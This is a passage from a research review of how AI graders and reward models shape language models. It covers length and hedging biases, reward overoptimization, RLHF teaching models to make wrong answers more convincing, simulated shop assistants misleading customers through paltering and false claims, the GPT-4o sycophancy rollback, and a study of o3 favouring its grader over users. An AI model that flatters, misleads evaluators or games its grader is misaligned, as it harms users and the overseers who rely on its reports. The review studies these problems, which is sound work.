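AI judges also differ in how they respond to length. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave six graders pairs of answers that took the same position in different styles. Most favoured the wordier answer, but Gemini 2.5 Flash clearly favoured the concise one. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how much a fixed string of harmless padding swayed judges. The bias was 0.547 for a very small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

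*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a grader should not ignore length altogether, since longer answers often contain more information. It also warns that correcting a reward model for one feature can make training push answers toward another. For example, penalising length alone may produce answers that are shorter but more boastful.

### Why some graders punish hedges and others reward them

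Early tests suggested that automated graders give lower scores to text that expresses doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gave an open reward model a question about a country's capital, followed by phrases that might begin a reply. Plain openings such as "The answer is" scored 4.03 on average, while openings that expressed doubt, such as "I think it's", scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap predicts that people would choose the plain wording 99.7% of the time. In the datasets behind that reward model, annotators chose hedged text only 9% less often than plain text. The reward model had apparently turned a mild human preference into an extreme one, though the phrases were odd things to score because they contained no answer.

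In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) made two copies of each complete answer and added a confidence rating of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models they tested consistently favoured the copy with the high rating, whether the answer was good or bad. The researchers then trained a reward model further on pairs in which the high-confidence copy was labelled better for good answers and worse for bad ones. It learned to favour low confidence on the bad answers.

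AI judges showed a similar bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for wording that signals how sure the writer is, especially wording that expresses doubt. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), research on such wording has found this penalty in AI judges but not in people. But Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did give cautious texts lower scores, so people's reactions probably depend on the task.

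Recent reward models have the same fault. Fein and colleagues took answers to general-knowledge, reasoning and mathematics questions and added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some of them. A sensible grader would rank firm correct answers first, followed by hedged correct answers, hedged wrong answers and firm wrong answers. All five reward models preferred firm wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. In the medical example, these graders might well prefer "The answer is 95%" to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 2%".

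In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (late 2026) found contrary evidence in VLFeedback, a dataset of answers to questions about images that GPT-4V had rated. Among pairs whose lengths differed by at most 15%, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones (2,664 versus 1,794).

The count includes "suggesting" and "indicating", which often introduce an inference without expressing much doubt. Leaving these words out lowers the ratio only slightly, to 1.44. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less, at 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones, so most of the difference comes from answers that hedge repeatedly.

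GPT-4V might have preferred these answers for some reason other than their hedging. Twelve models wrote them, and the models that describe images best may also hedge most. Liang and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. When they chose between candidate answers again using their own score, which estimates how much of an answer's content the image supports, the preferred and rejected answers contained almost equal numbers of hedges (a ratio of 1.02).

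They also ran an experiment on 96 answers from a small image model. They used fixed rules to change "there is" to "there appears to be", add an opening such as "Based on the visual information in the image", and append a sentence of filler. Three recent judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, scored the altered answers 0.17 to 0.20 points higher, on averages of a little over 2. Each judge also reported made-up content in one to three fewer answers after the changes.

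The experiment can't show that the hedges caused the increase, because the opening and the filler changed too. Scoring hedged answers higher also wouldn't always be a mistake. The judges thought that more than half of the original answers contained something false, and "there appears to be a dog" is a smaller error than "there is a dog" when the picture shows no dog.

Differences between the tasks could explain much of the conflict. A quiz question has one answer, and a doubtful preface lowers the grader's confidence in all of it. A description of an image makes dozens of claims, and a judge looking for false ones has less to object to when they are hedged. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to write captions using a judge that compares individual claims, penalizes excess hedging to keep the model from gaming the judge. It allows each caption a few uncertain phrases, depending on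 its length, and cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra one, or by 39% for five.

The kind of hedge probably matters too. "I'm not entirely sure" is about the writer's competence, while "appears to be" can sound like careful observation. In one set of results in *JudgeProfile* (2026), a judge chose the more assertive answer 64.9% of the time and the more qualified one 64.6% of the time, which suggests that a judge can favour both assertiveness and qualification. Both figures are close to those for depth and breadth, so qualifications may have won partly because thorough answers contain more of them. Testing the same hedges with both kinds of grader on both kinds of question would separate these explanations, but researchers do not yet seem to have done this.

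A grader can improve calibration only if its preference for or against hedges depends on whether the answer is likely to be right. Fein and colleagues tested this by adding "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers. They checked whether each reward model favoured higher confidence on questions where it could identify the correct answer itself, using a correlation where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation.

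They also tried a correction that needs no retraining. They estimated the direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a given confidence label, then subtracted the activity along that direction before the model computed its score.

| Reward model | Before correction | Half strength | Full strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
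| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full correction doubled the correlation for one of the larger models but removed useful information from two others, so a developer would have to tune it for each model. A similar correction for the phrase "I'm not entirely sure" worked more consistently. With it, all five reward models favoured firm wording on questions they could answer and hedged wording on questions they got wrong. They evidently contained some information about their own uncertainty, which their general preference for firm wording had hidden.

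### From a grader's preference to a model's habit

A win rate on matched pairs shows which wording a grader favours but not by how much, and the size of the lead affects training. Suppose one grader always scores a vague answer 0.01 points above a specific one, and another always scores it 0.5 points above. The vague answer has a 100% win rate with both graders. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of the vague answer by 1.05 with the first grader and by 12 with the second.

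A reward model's score gaps can change a great deal while most of its rankings stay the same. Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on a harmless comparison set of 1,000 pairs, in which the more polite of two sound medical answers was preferred. The model still ranked sound advice above harmful advice in about 90% of pairs, but the average lead shrank from 37 points to 3. If a developer updated a reward model this way and left β unchanged, training would discourage harmful advice much less strongly.

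The effect on accuracy can also be small. Fein and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem. Correcting the models for length raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Neither Fein and colleagues nor Bharadwaj and colleagues trained a model on their graders' scores. Liang and colleagues trained a small, 7-billion-parameter image model on preferences taken from AI ratings. On three sets of test questions, it produced 2.3 times as many hedges as before training. That total could rise just because the model wrote more, but the share of answers with at least one hedge also rose, from 11% to 55% on one of the sets. An AI judge's preference for hedges can therefore carry over into a model's writing. The result comes from one model describing images, so it doesn't show that assistants in general hedge for this reason.

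### Written rubrics

Rubrics give an AI judge explicit criteria for marking an answer, and are meant to stop it from relying on a general impression. Whether this discourages vague answers depends on the criteria. In the medical example, an answer that never estimates the user's chance of being ill would get full marks if the criteria were "mentions false positives" and "recommends seeing a doctor", but not if they included "states that the chance is about 2%".

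*Better Call Reward* (2026) proves that if legal answers are scored only on surface features, such as length and the number of citations, a model can do as well without reaching a conclusion as with one. In its experiment, the share of answers in the required format, with a conclusion that a program could extract, fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards. This was partly because the model's output was limited in length and its conclusion came last.

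The paper proposes adding a correctness term, so that a correct conclusion always earns extra reward. Where no answer key exists, developers could instead subtract points for failing to reach any conclusion. The paper estimates that a penalty of 0.5 would be enough on its scale. It also suggests asking for the conclusion first and limiting the reward for length. The penalty would make a model commit to a conclusion, but a firm wrong conclusion would avoid it just as well as a firm right one.

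*Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) describes training a model with a rubric tied to source documents. The judge sees the relevant passage and the list of criteria, while the model sees only the question. This lets the judge check the answer against a text instead of relying on how convincing it sounds. During training, scores rose on both the training questions and held-out questions, and fewer answers scored zero. But the same judging set-up produced all these scores, and the researchers had not yet compared its marks with those of people or other judges, so the rise shows only that the model learned to satisfy the rubric as this judge applied it.

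The missing comparison matters because a judge's marks can rise while the answers get worse by another standard. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained with small AI judges eventually earned very high scores from those judges, but their scores from a much larger judge, gpt-oss-120b, fell as training went on. They fell less when the small judge reasoned before giving its verdict. Developers can't count on a panel of AI judges to catch this problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found that majority voting did not reliably improve accuracy, because the judges' errors were not independent.

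## Training experiments that compare approval with accuracy

A grader's faults matter if training passes them on to the model. The most direct test is to train a model on approval, measure its accuracy independently, and see whether approval and accuracy rise together. Training a second model the same way but with a better grader helps show whether the grader is at fault, because accuracy can also stall for unrelated reasons, such as a bug.

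### Early gains in both

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions.

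On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, most of the preference-trained models also gave slightly more truthful and informative answers than GPT-3. They made up less information in tasks such as summarising, where the content should come from a supplied text. When the prompt told them to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, they tended to say too little rather than confidently state a falsehood, and GPT-3 was worse at this.

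These results count against the claim that preference training always makes models less truthful, but they don't show that preference training itself made these models more truthful. GPT-3 had received neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training, so the comparison combines the effects of both. The contractors also counted the invented facts, and would have missed any that convinced them. Preference training worsened performance on some public language tests, and the developers mixed in more text prediction to counter this.

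The contractors were also unusually well prepared, because OpenAI had screened and trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. But it asked them to put helpfulness first when grading for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation.

### Pushing a reward model too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because collecting human judgements at every stage of training is expensive. They treated its scores as the true quality of an answer and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models, using both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection.

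The score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while true quality rose and then fell. This pattern fits a model that maximises approval rather than one that stops at an acceptable score.

Two formulas fitted the gain in true quality, R. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model:

best-of-N: R = d · (a − b · d)

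reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. For example, if quality peaked when the reward model chose the best of 10 answers, all the gain would be gone when it chose the best of about 740. Gao and colleagues fitted the first curve to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

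Purely random errors in the reward model would not usually cause such a fall. If its score were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimising for the score would partly select for noise, but true quality would still rise. The fall therefore suggests another kind of error, such as the reward model greatly overrating a few types of answer.

Larger reward models and more comparisons raised peak quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, but its quality peaked after almost the same amount of drift. A penalty on drift worked like stopping training early and did not improve the quality reached at a given amount of drift. Gao and colleagues caution that this last result may depend on their training settings.

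The problem persists in methods that don't use a reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning fitted their results well. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

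More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the gain in true quality and tested its form with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard. They trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its choices. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the limit grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

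Increasing the number of comparisons from a thousand to a million therefore raises the limit by only about 40%, provided K is large enough. The formula also suggests that the allowed divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller allowance wastes data and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

All three studies used a model's judgment as the measure of "true" quality. The experiments therefore measure the loss from a reward model learning its graders' preferences imperfectly, but not the loss from the graders being wrong. In the medical example, if the large reward model scored the 95% answer higher, that answer would count as the better one.

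### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues used tasks with known answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) so that they could compare approval with correctness. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program that counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem (34 on average).

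For the reading task, the researchers trained Llama-2-7B with two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with 2.4 simple tests on average. The two-test rule had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

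People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and grader used in training | Change in approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | Verdicts that were mistaken |
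|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after | 31.3% before, 45.7% after |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three, and it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. After training with the task-specific reward model, readers judged the answers less accurately than chance. The figures for accepted wrong answers come only from questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in accuracy can't explain the increase.

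Carelessness doesn't explain the extra mistakes either. The readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model's training.

After training, errors in the answers were harder to find. Before training, a wrong argument about the passage might start by supporting one answer and end by supporting the other. Afterwards, wrong arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. Incorrect programs became more tangled, with fewer separate functions, so the students relied more on tests. In one case, the program written after training passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests,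 and its clear layout made the mistake easy to spot.

As a check, Wen and colleagues also rewarded models only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers increased much less. On the reading task, the models' arguments became unconvincing and often left readers unsure, because the quality of the arguments did not affect the reward.

### The re-examination

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but doubt that this experiment shows it happening under standard conditions. When they reran the original code for the reading task with the general reward model, reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. But the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

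They found the likely reason in the code, which cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to a few hundred. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened passages in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set lacked the information needed to identify the correct answer. Its judgement is reasonably credible, because with the full text it answered 95% of the training questions and 92% of the validation questions correctly. The reward models saw none of the passage. For most questions, the model therefore had to guess, and the grader could judge the guess only by how good it sounded.

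Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both the model and the grader, switched to the newer Llama-3.1-8B, and told the model to reason before answering. They also told the grader not to trust quotations that did not match the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it.

Chandna and colleagues also ran a version with the new model and instructions but the old shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement required the full text. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, even though the information was still missing. The older model or its instructions must therefore have contributed to the original fall, which the researchers attribute entirely to the missing information.

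The LessWrong version of the re-examination includes a reply from the original researchers. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the grader because real people with limited time can't check a long text. They add that cutting inputs is common in training software and that companies with less computing power may have to do it. They also say they never rewarded deception as such. Chandna and colleagues answer that the original paper mentions none of this, and that judges in the earlier studies it drew on had other help, such as debates between models or verified quotations.

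The reply is reasonable for the grader, since many raters do judge arguments about texts they have not read. It is less convincing for the model in training, because a developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text it is asked about. The people in the final study also had the full passage, so the grader in training had less information than the people it was meant to represent.

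Even so, the re-examination does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers after the model's training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. In their corrected run, the model still answered 28% of the questions wrong, and nobody measured how convincing those answers were. Training could improve accuracy and also make the remaining errors harder to catch. For the reading task, the original study shows what can happen when neither the model nor the grader has the information it needs.

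The programming result is more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. But the other descriptions were complete, and the grader could distinguish many wrong programs from right ones. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this experiment, but say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect. The main reservation is that the reward was a fixed rule imitating hurried testers, so the experiment shows more about incomplete checking than about training on people's preferences.

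### A shop assistant trained to satisfy customers

A grader may also lack information because the consequences of an answer come later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small models as shop assistants. Llama-3.1-70B played a customer who saw three products and needed a particular feature, such as an 8K screen. Only the assistant could see the list of features. The customer model chose the better of two conversations as soon as they ended.

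The researchers scored the outcome separately. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to the cheapest suitable product's. During training, satisfaction rose steadily while the outcome score fell below zero. The gap between satisfaction and outcomes also widened when the researchers trained models to recommend restaurants and university courses.

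They then trained other models the same way, but told the simulated customer how the purchase turned out before it graded the model. Satisfaction and outcomes now improved together. Since the two methods differed only in what the grader knew, this is good evidence that the missing information caused the harm.

Two hundred people later tried one of the two kinds of assistant.

| Measure | Graded before the outcome | Graded after the outcome |
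|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Outcome score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer could not have used the immediate ratings to tell which assistant was misleading people.

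Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, examined how the assistants graded before the outcome had misled customers. They varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product and recorded how often it claimed that the product had the required feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
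|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the assistant had no information, it acknowledged this 62.3% of the time before training and 9.7% afterwards. An older model, Llama-2-7B, changed similarly. Preference training replaced honest uncertainty with confident claims, the pattern DeVilling described. The experiment also measured the same models before training, a comparison his examples lack.

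To test whether the models had become confused about the facts, the researchers estimated each model's belief from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

An index of 0 means that the model's claims either always match its beliefs or always contradict them, and 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 with training. The researchers conclude that the model still had the information but had become less committed to reporting it.

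However, a higher index does not always mean indifference to the truth. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If it asserts everything it considers more than 50% likely, its index is 0.13. If the threshold is 10%, its index is 0.48, although its beliefs still determine every claim. The trained assistants might have lowered their standard for making a claim rather than ignored their beliefs, though this would also mislead customers.

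An AI judge also looked for four kinds of misleading language. In the shop conversations, all four became more common:

- Empty rhetoric, meaning flowery wording without substance, rose by 39.8%.
- Weasel words, such as "many experts say", rose by 26.8%.
- Paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, rose by 57.8%. An assistant might praise a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk.
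- Unverified claims rose by 55.6%.

Some of these did much more damage than others. In conversations with the trained model, paltering (telling selective truths) lowered the customer's outcome score by 0.89 and unverified claims lowered it by 0.53, with the other features held constant. Vagueness also increased, but weasel words and empty rhetoric had no clear effect on the score.

The labels for language are less reliable than the counts of false claims. People asked to find the same features agreed only slightly more than expected by chance (0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The judge matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of people agreed.

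The size of the effect also depends on the setting. The customer could not check the features, and the assistant could earn approval with good news. On two other sets of prompts, including one on politics, the four kinds of language increased by only 4% to 10%. In *RLHS*, average accuracy on a general test of invented content hardly changed, from 0.44 before training to 0.43 after. A model also replaced human raters throughout the training, so these experiments cannot show how often people would have rewarded the same false claims.

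### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon found the model praising almost any idea, including impractical and harmful ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that it validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and the next day began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

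The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already used several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness and safety. It believes that the update's combined changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user ratings probably increased the shift toward sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

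OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. The new model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests and said it would block future releases over behaviour problems, even when user trials looked good.

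The episode shows that a developer can train and release a markedly more sycophantic model while its measures of approval look good. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so the problem may have come from combining them. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no measurements of the model's accuracy before and after the update.

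The case fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about feedback from users on their own conversations. Chandna and colleagues also warn against treating such feedback as equivalent to hired raters' judgements. Testing the conjecture would require training otherwise identical models with and without the user ratings.

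## Training against checkable answers as a comparison

If training for approval leads models to give pleasing or evasive answers, grading them on correctness instead should change their behaviour. Developers now train models on a huge scale using checks of correctness, and models trained this way have helped solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for generations. Critics often blame human approval for confident guessing and for tailoring answers to the grader, but both faults can also arise when a program does the grading.

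### How the training works

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a computer scores a model's output using a check that the developer provides for each task, such as the known answer to a sum or a set of unit tests for a program. Kyars's *What is RLVR?* lists mathematics, code, formal proofs and the use of software tools among the suitable tasks.

In each round of training, the model writes several answers to the same question, the check scores each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and an update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts at the medical question end in the correct 2%, each of those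 four counts as +1.73 and each of the other twelve as −0.58. If all sixteen pass or all sixteen fail, every answer counts as zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A small run in *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) used 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each of 100 steps, or 51,200 answers in all. Commercial runs are far larger. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of Beam, a model whose developers spent just under four weeks on text prediction with 6,144 chips. They then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with about 10,500 chips and more than 100 million attempts at tasks.

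Such a check accepts only 2% as the answer to the medical question. But it gives full marks to a model that reaches 2% by faulty reasoning, and it passes a faulty program if there are too few tests to expose the fault.

Developers rarely rely on this training alone, because most requests have no answer key. No program can establish, for example, whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. Lambert lists supervised fine-tuning, preference training and verifiable rewards as the three ways of making a base model useful, and a modern recipe uses many rounds of training. Even DeepSeek's R1, the 2025 model that began the current era of reinforcement learning, went through four stages: fine-tuning on reasoning, reinforcement learning on reasoning, more fine-tuning on selected answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning. Its developers also trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement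 learning directly on the base model, but they used it only to seed the full model's reasoning.

By 2026 several developers were training separate specialist models for different subjects, then training one final model to imitate them all. A habit one specialist learned from its grader may therefore appear in the final model on subjects that grader never scored. Tests of a released model cannot easily show which grader produced a habit, so a clean comparison requires training the same starting model in two ways.

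Wen and colleagues included control runs that rewarded only correct answers. These runs are good evidence that rewarding approval in particular makes a model's errors more persuasive.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest evidence of what models with mixed training can do is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that he found it while working with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

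The next day, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof itself. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran more checks at the University of Waterloo. One covered nearly 1.5 million declarations and found no errors.

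Claude is a preference-trained assistant, so preference training evidently does not prevent a model from doing correct and decisive work on a very hard problem. This result counts against the claim that such training leaves models able to produce only safe generalities.

The proof is much weaker evidence about questions whose answers nothing checks. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report of months of repeated work with Claude under an expert's guidance. A proof checker can reject any number of bad attempts in that time, and the finished proof doesn't record how many there were or how confident they sounded. A user who asks about back pain normally gets the first attempt, with no checker to reject it. The proof also can't show which part of Claude's training was responsible for it, since nobody has reported giving the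 same problem to a version trained on only one kind of reward.

A pass-or-fail check also gives no credit for anything beyond passing. Alpöge published no readable paper, explaining that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, followed on 25 November. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that one too, and Lean accepts both equally. The first proof was completely correct, but only passable for a mathematician who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true.

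### Why exact grading can reward guessing

Models also invent facts, and DeVilling blamed this on human raters who dislike "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an explanation that doesn't involve raters. They asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

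Some wrong answers originate before any grading. A base model can learn spelling from its patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues proved that the share of such facts a well-calibrated base model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, at least about a fifth of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong. A model that always says "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would be useless at predicting text.

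Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this, because it gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right then has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten widely used language model tests they examined, which included tests of science, mathematics and programming, scored answers this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI judge with a ten-point rubric, under which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a made-up claim.

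Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, with nothing gained or lost for "I don't know". For a model whose chance of being right is p, the expected score of answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering gains a model points on average exactly when its confidence, p, is greater than the threshold, t. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points, so a model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

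Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is right 95% of the time on 60 familiar questions and 30% of the time on the other 40. The table compares answering all 100 with answering only the familiar 60.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Score if it answers everything | Score if it answers only the familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 38 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −24 | 48 |
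| 0.9 | 9 | −210 | 30 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, the guesser scores 12 points higher than the other model, although it makes 31 errors and the other makes 3. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will pick the guesser.

The same happens in training. Suppose that among 16 attempts at an obscure question, 4 are right, 8 are wrong and 4 say "I don't know". If right answers score 1 and all others score 0, the average is 0.25, and the update makes both the wrong answers and "I don't know" less likely. With a penalty of 3 for wrong answers, the average falls to −1.25, so "I don't know" scores above average and becomes more likely.

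On any single question, this pressure does not favor a wrong answer over "I don't know". Both score zero, so the formula for the ideal trained model leaves their relative odds unchanged and raises only the probability of the correct answer. Across questions, however, training rewards guessing. It cannot teach a model the answer to a question the model has never seen, but the model can learn a general habit of answering, which scores at least as well as not answering under pass-or-fail grading.

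Threshold scoring also discourages the opposite fault, evasion. If a grader treats the vague medical answer as "I don't know", it scores zero. When t is 0.75, a model that is 95% sure of the correct figure expects 0.8 points for stating it, so by evading it gives up most of what a correct answer would earn. The scoring thus favours a decisive answer when the model has good grounds for one and an admission of uncertainty when it doesn't. Raters who reward a confident tone, or reward caution everywhere, don't encourage the model to make that distinction.

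Kalai and colleagues offer an argument about incentives and a survey of tests, but they don't train a model on the new scoring. They also don't claim that human feedback is the main cause, and they cite evidence that preference training has reduced some false statements, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Their scheme covers only the choice between answering and abstaining, though they acknowledge that people express doubt in many other ways, such as leaving out a shaky detail or asking a question back. The scheme also needs a confidence threshold, which users don't state in ordinary conversation, and a threshold suitable for a pub quiz would be dangerously low for a question about a drug dose.

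### Models that track the grader

Training can raise a model's score by strengthening habits that happen to score well, even if the model has no notion of a grader. Alternatively, the model may learn to work out what the grader wants and do that. The two kinds of model look the same as long as graders and developers want the same thing, much as Cotra's Saints and Sycophants both do well in the child's tests.

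*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its users. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described an automatic code grader that rewards double quotation marks in programs, and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both styles work equally well, so a copy that adopts the grader's style is putting the grader's preference ahead of the users'.

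They repeated this with two other coding habits, and with OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law in place of the users. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions favored the grader more on average, though among the four main sets the increase was clear on two and mixed on the other two. The balance between users, leadership and the law changed much less, which counts against the idea that later versions had only become better at learning from documents.

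A test of honesty gave more striking results. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then got a task it could complete only with that tool.

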